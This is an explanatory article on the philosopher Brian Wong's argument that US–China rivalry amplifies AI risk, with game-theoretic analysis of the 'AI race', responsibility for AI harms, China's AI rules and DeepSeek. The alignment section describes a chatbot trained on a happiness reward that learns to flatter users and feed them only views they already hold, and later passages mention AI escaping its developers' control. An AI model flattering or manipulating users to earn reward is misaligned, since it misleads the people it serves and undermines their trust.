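# Brian Wong on US–China rivalry and the geopolitics of AI risk

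## Brian Wong's work and why Wong thinks rivalry makes AI more dangerous

Brian Y. S. Wong is an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Hong Kong who writes about political responsibility, Chinese politics and the effect of US–China rivalry on artificial intelligence. The United States and China lead the world in AI by most measures, and each government watches the other's progress with suspicion. Wong thinks this hostility makes AI more dangerous and that people who speak of an "AI race" misread the situation. Wong also thinks the two governments could work together on the worst risks without first settling their other quarrels. Wong has made this case mostly in columns for general readers, and at greater length in a book with Boris Babic, who teaches data science, philosophy and law at the same university.

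### Career, books and outside interests

Wong spent eight years at Oxford, starting with philosophy, politics and economics and ending with a doctorate in politics as a Rhodes Scholar. According to Integral Conversation's speaker biography *Brian Wong*, Wong also co-founded and was the first editor of the *Oxford Political Review*, which tries to bring political theory closer to practice.

Most of Wong's academic work asks what people owe for wrongs they did not personally commit. *On Relational Injustice*, a student essay that took second place in an Oxford ethics prize, asks whether colonialism could have been wrong even if it had brought more benefits than harms. *Moral Debt* (2026) considers what the living owe for colonialism, slavery and war. According to the summary in Rhodes House's *Brian Wong on 'Moral Debt'*, Wong argues that the descendants of victims inherit claims to reparation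 against those who inherit from the perpetrators. The argument works best against groups organised enough to count as agents in their own right. *Reparative Justice in Authoritarian States* (2025) turns to citizens whose governments commit injustices. Wong argues that some of these citizens have responsibilities to compensate, oppose, commemorate or apologise, because of what they are able to do and because they in some sense authorise the state.

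Wong came to AI through questions about both colonialism and authoritarianism. He saw a colonial problem in the use of low-paid workers in poorer countries to label training data, and was also interested in how AI supports authoritarian regimes and may threaten them. Wong does not regard authoritarianism as uniformly bad, and concedes that this view is controversial.

Accounts differ on whether Wong's book with Babic, *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, has been published. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Thailand's *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2026) advertised a launch for 25 February 2026. That spring, in *The Middle Powers' Stag Hunt*, an episode of the Canadian think tank CIGI's podcast Policy Prompt, the hosts introduced the book as recently published. In June, Wong still called it "upcoming" from Cambridge University Press. Babic and Wong set out much of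 its argument on the podcast.

Wong also has paying clients. On the podcast, Wong spoke openly about helping multinationals, hedge funds and banks, mainly in Asia, understand Chinese foreign policy. The business school INSEAD's profile, *Brian Wong*, also lists family offices, which manage rich families' money. It is not obvious which way such work would bias a writer. A manufacturer with plants in both countries benefits from calm, but a hedge fund can profit from instability, and a geopolitical adviser can sell more advice when relations are bad.

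Wong's main columns on AI safety appeared on China-US Focus, a website that the China–United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong publishes. The site's declared purpose is dialogue between the two countries, so a plea for cooperation fits it well. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) disclosed research funding from the HKU Musketeers Foundation Institute of Data Science in their *Fortune* column on Southeast Asia, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*.

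### Alignment and existential risk

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what people want or what is good for them. These two goals can conflict, as Wong shows in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026) with the example of a chatbot whose main objective is to make its user feel happier after a conversation. A device monitors the user for signs of happiness and feeds them back as a reward, so the chatbot becomes more likely to repeat whatever pleased the user. The chatbot starts to flatter the user, or shows only opinions and information that the user already favours. It does what its makers trained it to do, but the result may still be bad for the user.

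It is harder to say why it is bad. The chatbot may produce the wrong kind of happiness, or the happiness may not last because it is built on falsehoods. A device that tracked the user over years instead of minutes might solve the second problem, but better measurement would not solve the first, because the makers would have chosen the wrong target.

Wong leaves that dispute open and turns to a case on which the rival accounts agree. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, and an AI agent that posed one would count as misaligned under any of the definitions. That is hard to deny, but Wong also claims near-unanimous agreement that such agents will appear if alignment fails, which is too strong. The figure Wong cites is the judgement of one researcher, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI leads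 to human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. Even by that estimate, humanity has at least an 80% chance of avoiding extinction from AI in that period.

A flattering chatbot is far from causing human extinction, but Wong thinks AI could become that dangerous through the jobs people give it. A system that pursues the wrong target does limited damage in a chat window. It can do much more when it guides autonomous weapons, works out how best to paralyse a transport network, or acts as an assistant to millions of people at once. Rivalry matters to Wong's argument because politics partly determines how soon people hand over such jobs and how much checking they do first.

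### How rivalry and AI risk compound each other

Wong's central claim is that the risks of AI and the risks of geopolitical conflict increase each other. According to HDFF's *Book Talk by Dr. Brian Wong, Faculty of Political Science, Chulalongkorn University*, a summary of a talk in Bangkok, Wong described AI as a "risk multiplier". On this view, better relations between Washington and Beijing would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe as well as the chance of war, so ordinary diplomacy would also make AI safer. Wong draws this conclusion in *If the U.S. and China Can’t Work Together on AI Regulation* (2023), writing that those who work for better relations are also working to stop humanity "inadvertently sleepwalking into Armageddon".

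The same column names three ways mistrust could have this effect, but it does so in one long sentence and gives no experiment or case for any of them, so the steps need filling in.

The first concerns training data. China restricts outside access to much of its data, and leading American AI companies do not offer their services in mainland China or Hong Kong. Wong fears that models trained on such different material will develop "hostile" judgments and preferences about the other country. This would raise the risk of conflict only if the two bodies of text express different attitudes, the models pick up the difference, the difference remains after developers adjust the models following initial training, and it then affects something that matters, such as advice to an official or an action that an AI agent takes by itself.

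The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because Wong conflates two kinds of separation. Blocking Chinese customers from an American chatbot deprives its developer of their conversations, but it does not remove Chinese writing from the public web. Models also cross the border more easily than data does. Wong and colleagues describe a surge in Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Governments can also restrict access to models. Wong and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the American company Anthropic to restrict its most advanced models to US nationals, though the order was short-lived.

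A bias could also come mainly from a developer's deliberate adjustments rather than from the training text. To tell these causes apart, researchers could ask American and Chinese models the same questions about the two countries, in English and in Chinese, and then swap the countries' names. If the answers changed with the language of the question, the training text would be the more likely cause; if they changed with the developer's nationality, the adjustments would be. The distinction matters because restrictions on training data would not address a bias that a company had added on purpose. Wong's proposal covers "data and methods", which is broad enough to include both. Even so, a model that scores one country lower on a questionnaire would not necessarily recommend attacking it, and the danger depends on that step from opinion to action.

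Wong's second mechanism is the military use of dual-use AI, meaning AI with both civilian and military applications. On the podcast, Wong gave the example of a commander who knows the dangers of using untested language models to pick out targets but insists on using them because "now's the time". Rivalry creates this urgency because a force that expects its opponent to field such a system next year has a reason to skip some testing this year. A flaw that testing would have caught then emerges during a confrontation. Wong makes this point in the 2026 column, arguing that without a shared way of evaluating models, the two powers may discover dangerous behaviour only when they are already in a standoff. The other side then has no quick way to tell whether a system malfunctioned or followed orders. According to HDFF, Wong also holds that AI speeds up escalation, which leaves less time to find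 out, and wants human gatekeepers to keep the final say in high-stakes decisions.

Armies have their own reason to avoid weapons that fail, and they would adopt AI for other wars even if the United States and China were on good terms. So the mechanism accounts for some extra haste and danger in a crisis, on top of a trend that would continue anyway. How much extra is an empirical question. Wong's account requires both that the models tend to escalate and that officers under pressure follow their advice. A crisis simulation in which language models play national leaders could test only the first.

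The last of the three involves what Wong calls cyber-mercenaries, hackers who sell their skills and who might attack AI-based systems to stoke a conflict. In 2026 Wong added fanatical groups and rogue states, which might even demand payment by exploiting the fear of what a badly aligned, unpredictable agent will do next. Babic gave the present-day example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. Users grant it extensive permissions, and it then carries out tasks by itself, with harms that can cross borders.

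Rivalry does little to cause such attacks, since a criminal can target a hospital network whatever the state of relations between Washington and Beijing. But it affects how the two governments respond. With a little trust, they can exchange evidence and identify a third party, but without it each may mistake the attack for the other's work, which is what a provocateur would want. This seems the most persuasive of the mechanisms as an argument for cooperation, because both governments are potential victims and neither has to give up an advantage to deal with it.

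Competition between companies complicates Wong's whole account. An American laboratory hurrying to release a model may be thinking more about a domestic competitor than about China. Babic and Wong recognise this, and FCCT summarises their book as saying that technology firms often drive the process by which AI risks and geopolitical tensions reinforce each other. But if commercial competition accounts for most of the haste, better relations between the two governments would improve safety less than Wong's language about Armageddon suggests. Wong has not estimated how much each kind of competition contributes. Babic and Wong also argue that the contest resembles a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for all but only if the others cooperate too. That argument is about whether states would gain by cooperating, and it doesn't address how much of the haste comes from companies.

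### Who answers for the harm

Babic and Wong think that both of the usual ways of assigning responsibility are mistaken when one of these mechanisms causes deaths. Their reasons follow from Wong's earlier writing on inherited and collective guilt.

The liability model assigns blame for a harm to identifiable people or organisations, based on what they intended or knowingly caused. It works well when an engineer trains a chatbot to produce racist content because he is a racist, or in the case of the commander with the untested targeting system. It works badly when nobody intended the harm and few of those involved understood what the system would do. Wong thinks such cases are common, particularly with less conspicuous kinds of AI that recognise faces or make small decisions in running an energy grid. People looking for a culprit then tend to blame whoever was most closely involved, such as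 a junior member of the design team, the low-level official who signed off on a language model for government communications, or a teacher who shared an AI subscription with a student. Wong borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for their position. They absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash, though they had little power over the outcome and often little understanding of it.

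The alternative is the forward-looking social connection model of the late political theorist Iris Marion Young. Under this model, everyone whose actions connect them to an injustice shares a political responsibility, without blame, to help put it right. The teacher and the official therefore escape blame. Wong objects that, taken to the extreme, the model also excuses those who deserve blame most. Someone who has grown rich and influential by selling AI to the military can say that the engineers built the system, that everyone involved is merely "connected" to the result, and that blame is unproductive anyway. This criticism is only partly fair to Young, who meant the model to supplement ordinary liability and still blamed people who knowingly do wrong. It applies more strongly to companies and officials who find the language of shared responsibility convenient.

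Babic and Wong therefore want to combine the two. They described the combination only in outline on the podcast, but an example shows roughly how it would work. If an army used a language model to choose targets and the model picked a bus full of civilians, blame would fall on the commander who knew that nobody had tested the system and on any executive who sold it while concealing its failures. The analyst who approved the target in good faith would not be to blame, but would still have a duty to help prevent it from happening again, by giving evidence or by refusing to use the system. The manufacturer and the ministry would share that duty on a larger scale. They would have to make structural reforms, with more openness about how the system works and incentives changed so that companies no longer profit by avoiding responsibility.

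It is hard to decide who belongs in which group. Paul Samson, one of the podcast's hosts, asked whether anyone could pinpoint wrongdoing inside an opaque system, and whether an honest mistake should count the same as an intentional act. Wong's examples suggest a test of knowledge, intention and power, which works for the racist engineer and the teacher but less well for an executive who took care not to find out. Excusing ignorance would reward that executive, but punishing it may also punish an official who had no means of knowing. Babic and Wong would presumably answer that greater openness makes it harder to plead ignorance, but that depends on institutions that mostly do not exist yet.

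Babic's legal argument explains why they look for those institutions above the state. Babic said the European Union's AI Act responds to a fear of large companies running secret systems without people's knowledge. OpenClaw is open to inspection and its users consent to what it does, so much of the law does not address the damage it might cause. Lawsuits come after the harm, and no national court covers everyone involved when the developer, user and victim live in different countries. Babic therefore proposes multilateral bodies with their own means of mediation and arbitration. For harm that crosses between the United States and China, both governments would have to accept such a body's authority, and the mistrust Wong describes gives each a reason to refuse.

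## Is there an AI race? The argument that both sides gain by cooperating

A government that believes it is in a race has good reason to refuse shared oversight, because anything that slows it down helps its rival. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think this belief is mistaken. They criticize race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win at the other's expense. They wrote the column for *Fortune* soon after President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China one of its advanced chips and critics accused him of selling out national security.

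Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) also gathered essays against the race framing in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, from contributors as different as the historian of war Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. Babic and Wong go further than most critics by saying which game the two countries are playing instead.

### What a race would need

On Policy Prompt, Babic compared AI with the space race. The United States and the Soviet Union knew when that contest would end and what the winner would get, and a country sure to come second was better off not spending the money. Babic sees no such endpoint in AI and doubts that a country gains anything by refusing to cooperate. Wong suspects that the competitors may not be pursuing the same goal. At the Bangkok talk that HDFF summarised, Wong contrasted economies that want to use AI to improve factories and supply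 chains with others that want to automate office work.

Babic also argued that AI has no equivalent of nuclear secrets, since researchers everywhere know the underlying mathematics. Babic cited NeurIPS, a leading computer science conference, which had just said it would not accept papers from institutions on a US restricted list. The announcement drew a backlash, and Babic did not know whether the policy would last. Babic thought the policy was bad for the United States itself, because the American organisation that runs the conference would be turning away other countries' best research.

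That is a good argument for open conferences, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to hide. Companies keep the trained parameters of their best models secret. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, think these companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing the parameters (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

The column's main premise is that AI models are excludable but not rivalrous. Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. OpenAI could shut out Chinese users, but someone in Shanghai who runs a DeepSeek model leaves no less of it for someone in Chicago. According to Babic and Wong, racers typically compete for the opposite kind of good, one that is rivalrous but not excludable. They conclude that the situation looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

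### The stag hunt

The game comes from a parable in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each hunter's share of the stag is worth 4, a rabbit is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In each cell below, the American payoff comes first.

| | China hunts the stag | China hunts a rabbit |
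|---|---|---|
| United States hunts the stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States hunts a rabbit | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. This game has two, because a country's payoff drops from 4 to 3 if it switches to rabbits when both are hunting the stag, and from 3 to 0 if it switches to the stag when both are hunting rabbits. Both countries prefer the equilibrium in which they hunt the stag, but neither can reach it alone. Babic thinks the United States and China are now stuck in the other one, and that mathematics can't get them out because the remaining problem is political.

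In Babic and Wong's stag hunt, the stag represents the benefits of cooperation, which are avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating or using AI recklessly in a conflict, and gaining commercially from developing AI together.

If a country thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, hunting the stag is worth 4p on average, while a rabbit is worth 3 whatever the other does. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if the country trusts the other enough to put p at 0.75 or higher. A government that thought its rival slightly more likely than not to cooperate would still be right to hunt rabbits.

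This is why the word "race" matters so much to Wong. In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that keeps hearing that its rival is racing may start to race even if it would have preferred not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2025, they did not think a race to build the most advanced AI had begun, citing low government investment and the flow of researchers between countries. But if each side would do better by racing no matter what the other did, dropping the word would achieve very little.

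### Do the payoffs follow from the kind of good?

A game is a stag hunt if the players rank the outcomes in a certain order, and knowing whether a good is rivalrous or excludable isn't enough to tell us that order. A method of breaking codes has the same two properties as an AI model, because two enemies could both know it and its owner can keep it secret. Yet each enemy would much prefer to be the only one who knows it. The stag also doesn't fit Babic and Wong's description, because meat that one hunter eats is gone for the other.

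The column's illustration of a race has a similar problem. Babic and Wong describe the scene in *Rebel Without a Cause* where two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Game theorists call this chicken. Each driver wants to keep going if the other will swerve, but to swerve if the other will keep going. A runner in a race wants to go fast whatever the others do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety tests based on such games, treats brinkmanship as chicken, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and races for new capabilities as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Washington and Beijing are quite possibly playing all three games at once, over different things.

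*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, works out when each game applies. In its model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x, so the gain from speeding up is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). Speeding up also lowers each country's payoff by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt.

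Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back while its rival speeds up has a 30% chance of winning. Speeding up too would raise that chance to 50%, a gain of 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the winner shared its technology so freely that coming second was worth 8, the gain would be only 0.4, and a much smaller risk would be enough to make restraint stable.

Babic and Wong's two properties could therefore have opposite effects on the gap between first and second place. Using a model does not use it up, so the winner could narrow the gap by sharing it cheaply. But the winner can also withhold the model, which may keep the gap wide. Babic and Wong themselves cite an example of withholding, Altman's decision to exclude Chinese users.

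When Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in each round, cooperation was harder to sustain if AGI was likely to arrive soon, because the steady benefits of restraint had less time to add up.

### Relative gains and decisive advantage

In the table, each country cares only about its own payoff, but rivals also care about who is ahead. Suppose each country subtracts a fraction w of the other's payoff from its own. Sharing the stag is then worth 4 − 4w to each. A country that goes after a rabbit while the other waits for the stag still gets 3, because the other's payoff is 0. Once w exceeds 0.25, the rabbit is worth more and cooperation stops being an equilibrium. For w between 0.25 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would still be better off sharing the stag. When w reaches 1, one side's gain is the other's loss, as race framing implies.

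Even a little rivalry makes trust harder. The required probability of cooperation becomes 3/(4 − 4w), which is 0.83 when w is 0.1 and 0.94 when w is 0.2. So the two countries might not cooperate even if Babic and Wong are right that both would gain by it.

The best reason for a high w is military. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with Babic that a race needs a finish line, and point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race. But they think the finish line for AI could be a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Only one side can hold such an advantage, so if a lead in AI could deliver it, the prize would be rivalrous even though the models are not.

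They doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate its rival. A country with very advanced AI might dominate one with today's systems, but not one only slightly behind. The winner would therefore need a large lead, and the loser could respond with theft or sabotage. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading country might lose control of it and have no advantage to use.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. No country could rehearse the destruction of an entire arsenal under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a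 government that wrongly thought its rival would soon be able to destroy its arsenal might still attack first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their own case with a series of payoff tables. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racer 0, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races, so a nervous government would still race. A penalty for racing alone could change its mind, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to recommend enforceable agreements and perhaps deterrence.

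Shared danger supports Wong's argument more strongly than the theory of goods does. If both countries in the stag hunt lose 2 whenever either races, because of the risk of catastrophe, the required probability of cooperation falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Cooperation also holds under stronger rivalry than before, breaking down only when w exceeds 0.5.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar calculation for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mutual restraint is stable if the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe, both compared with nobody building superintelligence. For someone who thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10%.

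The harm from losing to the rival does not appear in the formula, but it affects how much trust each side needs. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, W at 1 and D at 9, each side needs to be 44% sure that the other will hold back if the harm from losing the race is 1, and 71% sure if it is 5. A government that dreads Chinese or American domination can therefore accept every premise about catastrophic risk and still race, because it does not trust the other side enough.

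### Is it safer to be ahead or level?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears a race, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Wong's. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the US and China were equally advanced, nothing would stop either from pressing on, because AI has so much economic and military value. He argued that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on making its systems safe. He therefore wanted to widen the American lead through export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the policy would also help its business, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

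Amodei expected little from diplomacy because no one has authority over both governments. But a single American law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each knows its competitors must take the same precautions. Amodei thought agreements with China were worth trying and might make things 10% safer, and that really compelling evidence of danger could change the situation. This last point is close to the stag hunt with shared danger. Amodei and Wong differ over how much danger the two governments already recognise, and over what to do until they recognise more.

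The plan depends on a long lead, but *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes open models repeatedly closing the gap to the best systems within months. The plan also depends on China not seeing the lead as a threat. In a January 2026 essay summarised by The Decoder, Amodei favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in Davos that month he also likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A Chinese official who read either remark would find it hard to believe that the United States wanted its lead only for safety tests.

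The historian Hal Brands defends American superiority on broader grounds in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), an eighteen-chapter volume he edited. According to a review by Amer Alnajar, Brands thinks that Cold War ideas of stability are misleading and that American advantage is the "bedrock" of stability once AGI arrives. Some other contributors make this harder to accept. Mark Leonard expects AI to become a commodity, which would wipe out the advantage of being first. Jacquelyn Schneider finds from experiments and war games that fear leads to pre-emptive attack much less often than anger or overconfidence do. A country with a big lead has more reason to be overconfident. Alnajar also notes that the book has no Chinese, Indian or Global South contributors, which is a weakness in a book about how rivals would react to American power.

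Simon Goldstein, a colleague of Wong's in Hong Kong, and the law professor Peter Salib reply more directly in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. Likewise, as the United States and China draw level, each becomes more likely to lose, so the race is worth less to both.

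Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach what looks like the opposite result. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear it less, they may be in a stag hunt, where a pause depends on each trusting the other to pause too. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Amodei's plan has to guard against. The range of conditions in which both race, whatever each expects the other to do, is largest when they are nearly level, because a little extra speed could then decide the outcome.

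These results are compatible because they answer different questions. Goldstein and Salib mainly compare a race with a deal to call it off, and a deal looks better when the sides are even. Roussel and colleagues ask what one state should do if the other has already paused, and cheating is also most tempting when the sides are even. Parity therefore gives both countries a stronger reason both to sign an agreement and to break it, which makes verification more important.

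Goldstein and Salib answer the worry about cheating by arguing that each step ahead may be worth more than the one before, so the first steps away from a tie are worth the least. This works if advantage builds up gradually, but not if whoever reaches advanced AI first, even by a small margin, takes the whole prize. Nobody yet knows which would happen.

### More than two players

All these models have two players, which Wong (2025) thinks is a mistake. *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* argues that governments and companies outside the United States and China have interests of their own. American allies that are essential to the chip supply chain may not always follow Washington. The European Union can influence firms and governments beyond its borders because they depend on its market and adapt to its rules.

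Wong told the Bangkok audience that a country's ministries, armies, regulators and companies pursue different aims, even in authoritarian states. A stag hunt with China and the United States as the two players leaves out these differences. An American company, for example, may gain from a race that harms the country as a whole. But each government can pass laws that bind its own companies, so the two can make a deal before every laboratory agrees.

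On Policy Prompt, Wong's main example of a small country with room to act was Kenya, which published a national AI strategy in 2025. Kenyan developers adapt models such as Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini with local data, including text in Swahili, rather than trying to build rivals to American or Chinese models. Uses include forecasting malnutrition, precision farming and primary healthcare. In the *Fortune* column, Babic and Wong point to energy in Saudi Arabia, specialised applications in France and Israel, and engineers in India.

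Kenya's strategy seems sensible, but it gives Kenya more power over how people use AI there than over how the leading companies build it. oiip argues that countries outside the contest for the most advanced models face a different strategic situation, since they can get good enough AI without building such models. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that few places have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. Wong also recognises that smaller countries are limited by what HDFF reports as an "energy trilemma": they may struggle to have their own AI systems, meet climate commitments and grow their economies all at once.

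Middle powers, the states with enough resources or standing to influence AI without leading it, could do more together. Babic concedes that they face their own coordination problem, though they have more interests in common than they may realise. Wong suggests they aim for alignment, by which he means governments' interests coinciding on a particular issue, instead of unity. He does not expect a declaration signed by almost 200 countries to make AI safe. He thinks ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, matters only as far as it is useful to its members. BRICS and the Asia-Pacific trade pacts show that governments can act together on a few issues while disagreeing about the rest.

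In a stag hunt, players who would cooperate in a pair might not cooperate in a larger group. Suppose five players must all cooperate to catch the stag, and each does so independently with probability 0.9. For any one player, the probability that the other four all cooperate is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66. That is below the 0.75 needed to make hunting the stag worthwhile, so all five should hunt rabbits. With only two players, the probability would be 0.9, which is high enough. For five players to reach 0.75, each would have to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93.

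The odds may be better than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that each player decides independently, and a firm commitment from Washington and Beijing would make others more likely to join. Wong's looser coalitions would also improve the odds. If a player needs any three of the other four to cooperate, instead of all four, the probability of success rises to 0.95. That could work for shared standards or for joint research on farming and health, where a group can succeed without one of its members. But keeping the most powerful systems safe requires both the United States and China.

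## China's AI rules, DeepSeek and American chip controls

No agreement on the most dangerous AI systems will work unless the Chinese government wants one and can make its own companies comply. Wong is more sympathetic to that government's AI policy than its American critics are, and doubts that the United States can hold China back by withholding chips.

### What Beijing's rules are for

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and several ministries issued interim measures on generative AI. In Wong's reading, the government was trying to protect the industry's commercial interests, because AI was becoming important to economic growth, while acting early against risks to the public. He thought American officials could learn from the breadth of the Chinese rules, and Chinese officials from how American companies, legislators and technical advisers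 debate policy with one another. He criticized both countries' rules for not dealing with harm beyond their own borders.

Wong later gave a darker account in a Bangkok talk, which, according to HDFF, covered how authoritarian governments use AI to track dissent, automate censorship and predict protests so they can prevent them. Wong also described disputes between regulators over jurisdiction, which make enforcement less uniform than outsiders assume.

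The 2023 measures are part of the censorship. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Audrye Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) point out that any model offered to the public must reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch. (Audrye Wong, who studies Chinese statecraft at the American Enterprise Institute, is a different person from Brian Wong.) Under TC260-003, a technical standard for applying these rules, a developer samples 4,000 items from each body of training text and must reject the whole source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. The developer must also suspend users who keep trying to get forbidden answers. Audrye Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that Beijing has so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of the regime's security.

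Basu's essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), extends this criticism to diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point plan for governing AI worldwide and proposed an international organisation to go with it. Basu thinks Beijing wants global rules that resemble its domestic ones, and that it gains leverage by supplying poorer countries with the equipment AI runs on. Basu adds that any leading power behaves this way, as the United States did when it shaped the rules of the internet. So far developing countries have bought China's products and attended its workshops without endorsing its vision.

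None of this defeats Wong's case for cooperation, which depends only on Beijing fearing that it could lose control of a powerful AI system. A government preoccupied with its own survival has an obvious reason to fear that, but it is harder to tell whether Beijing does. In April 2026 two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video a panel on runaway AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill. Wong found this encouraging, along with President Trump's remark two weeks later that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". But Xue and Zeng are academics, though they also take part in Beijing's work on AI governance, and the remark about guardrails came from Trump rather than Xi.

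Audrye Wong and Fedasiuk accept that Chinese rules share some aims with American ones, such as keeping AI out of the hands of bioterrorists, but suspect that much of China's international engagement is for show. That engagement would be more convincing if Beijing had held back a capable Chinese model because it was dangerous. Officials could do so through the registry, but the 4,000-item test would not help them decide, because it checks for objectionable text and can't show whether a model could break into a power grid.

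### Does regime type matter?

On Policy Prompt, the host Vass Bednar summarised Wong's view as being that regime type matters less than the "power distance" between elites and disempowered people. Wong defended the idea by pointing to the United States, where people elect their representatives but have no vote over the companies that use most of the computing power, and lobbyists influence those companies' regulators. Americans can avoid corporate surveillance only through great personal sacrifice. Wong argued that someone in a nominal democracy may therefore feel no more able to influence AI than someone under a non-democratic government.

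Employees who feel powerless can have more power than they think. Audrye Wong and Fedasiuk describe how Google left mainland China in 2010 rather than keep censoring its search results. When the company tried to return in 2018 through a project called Dragonfly, its employees protested and the plan collapsed. Staff at a Chinese company could not defeat the rule on core socialist values this way, because the state imposes it on every competitor too.

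A weaker version of Wong's claim is easier to defend. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI creates pressures and opportunities under every kind of regime and does not simply favour autocracies. On catastrophic risk, Wong could add that a few people make the important decisions in both countries. But regime type affects how likely the public is to hear about a bad decision, which matters a good deal to a foreign government trying to tell whether its partner is keeping a promise.

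### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In his *South China Morning Post* column *DeepSeek success shouldn't be seen as a win for China*, Wong described its performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reported that R1 was 90% cheaper than o1 and nearly twice as fast, though o1 Pro, a more expensive version of o1, still gave better answers. A week after the release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

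Wong attributed the success partly to DeepSeek's flat organisation. The company hired recent graduates of Chinese universities and let them choose much of their own work, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that "experience is not that important". Wong also credited DeepSeek's openness. The company published its methods and let anyone download the model. Liang thought it lost nothing by this. He said in an interview, quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), that any advantage from keeping AI secret would be "short-lived".

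The flat organisation can't explain much, because many other leading Chinese technology firms share it, according to Wong, and they did not produce R1. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to money and hardware. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that had built its own data centres for automated trading and employed engineers used to saving billionths of a second. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced in the world. Only four other Chinese companies had as many.

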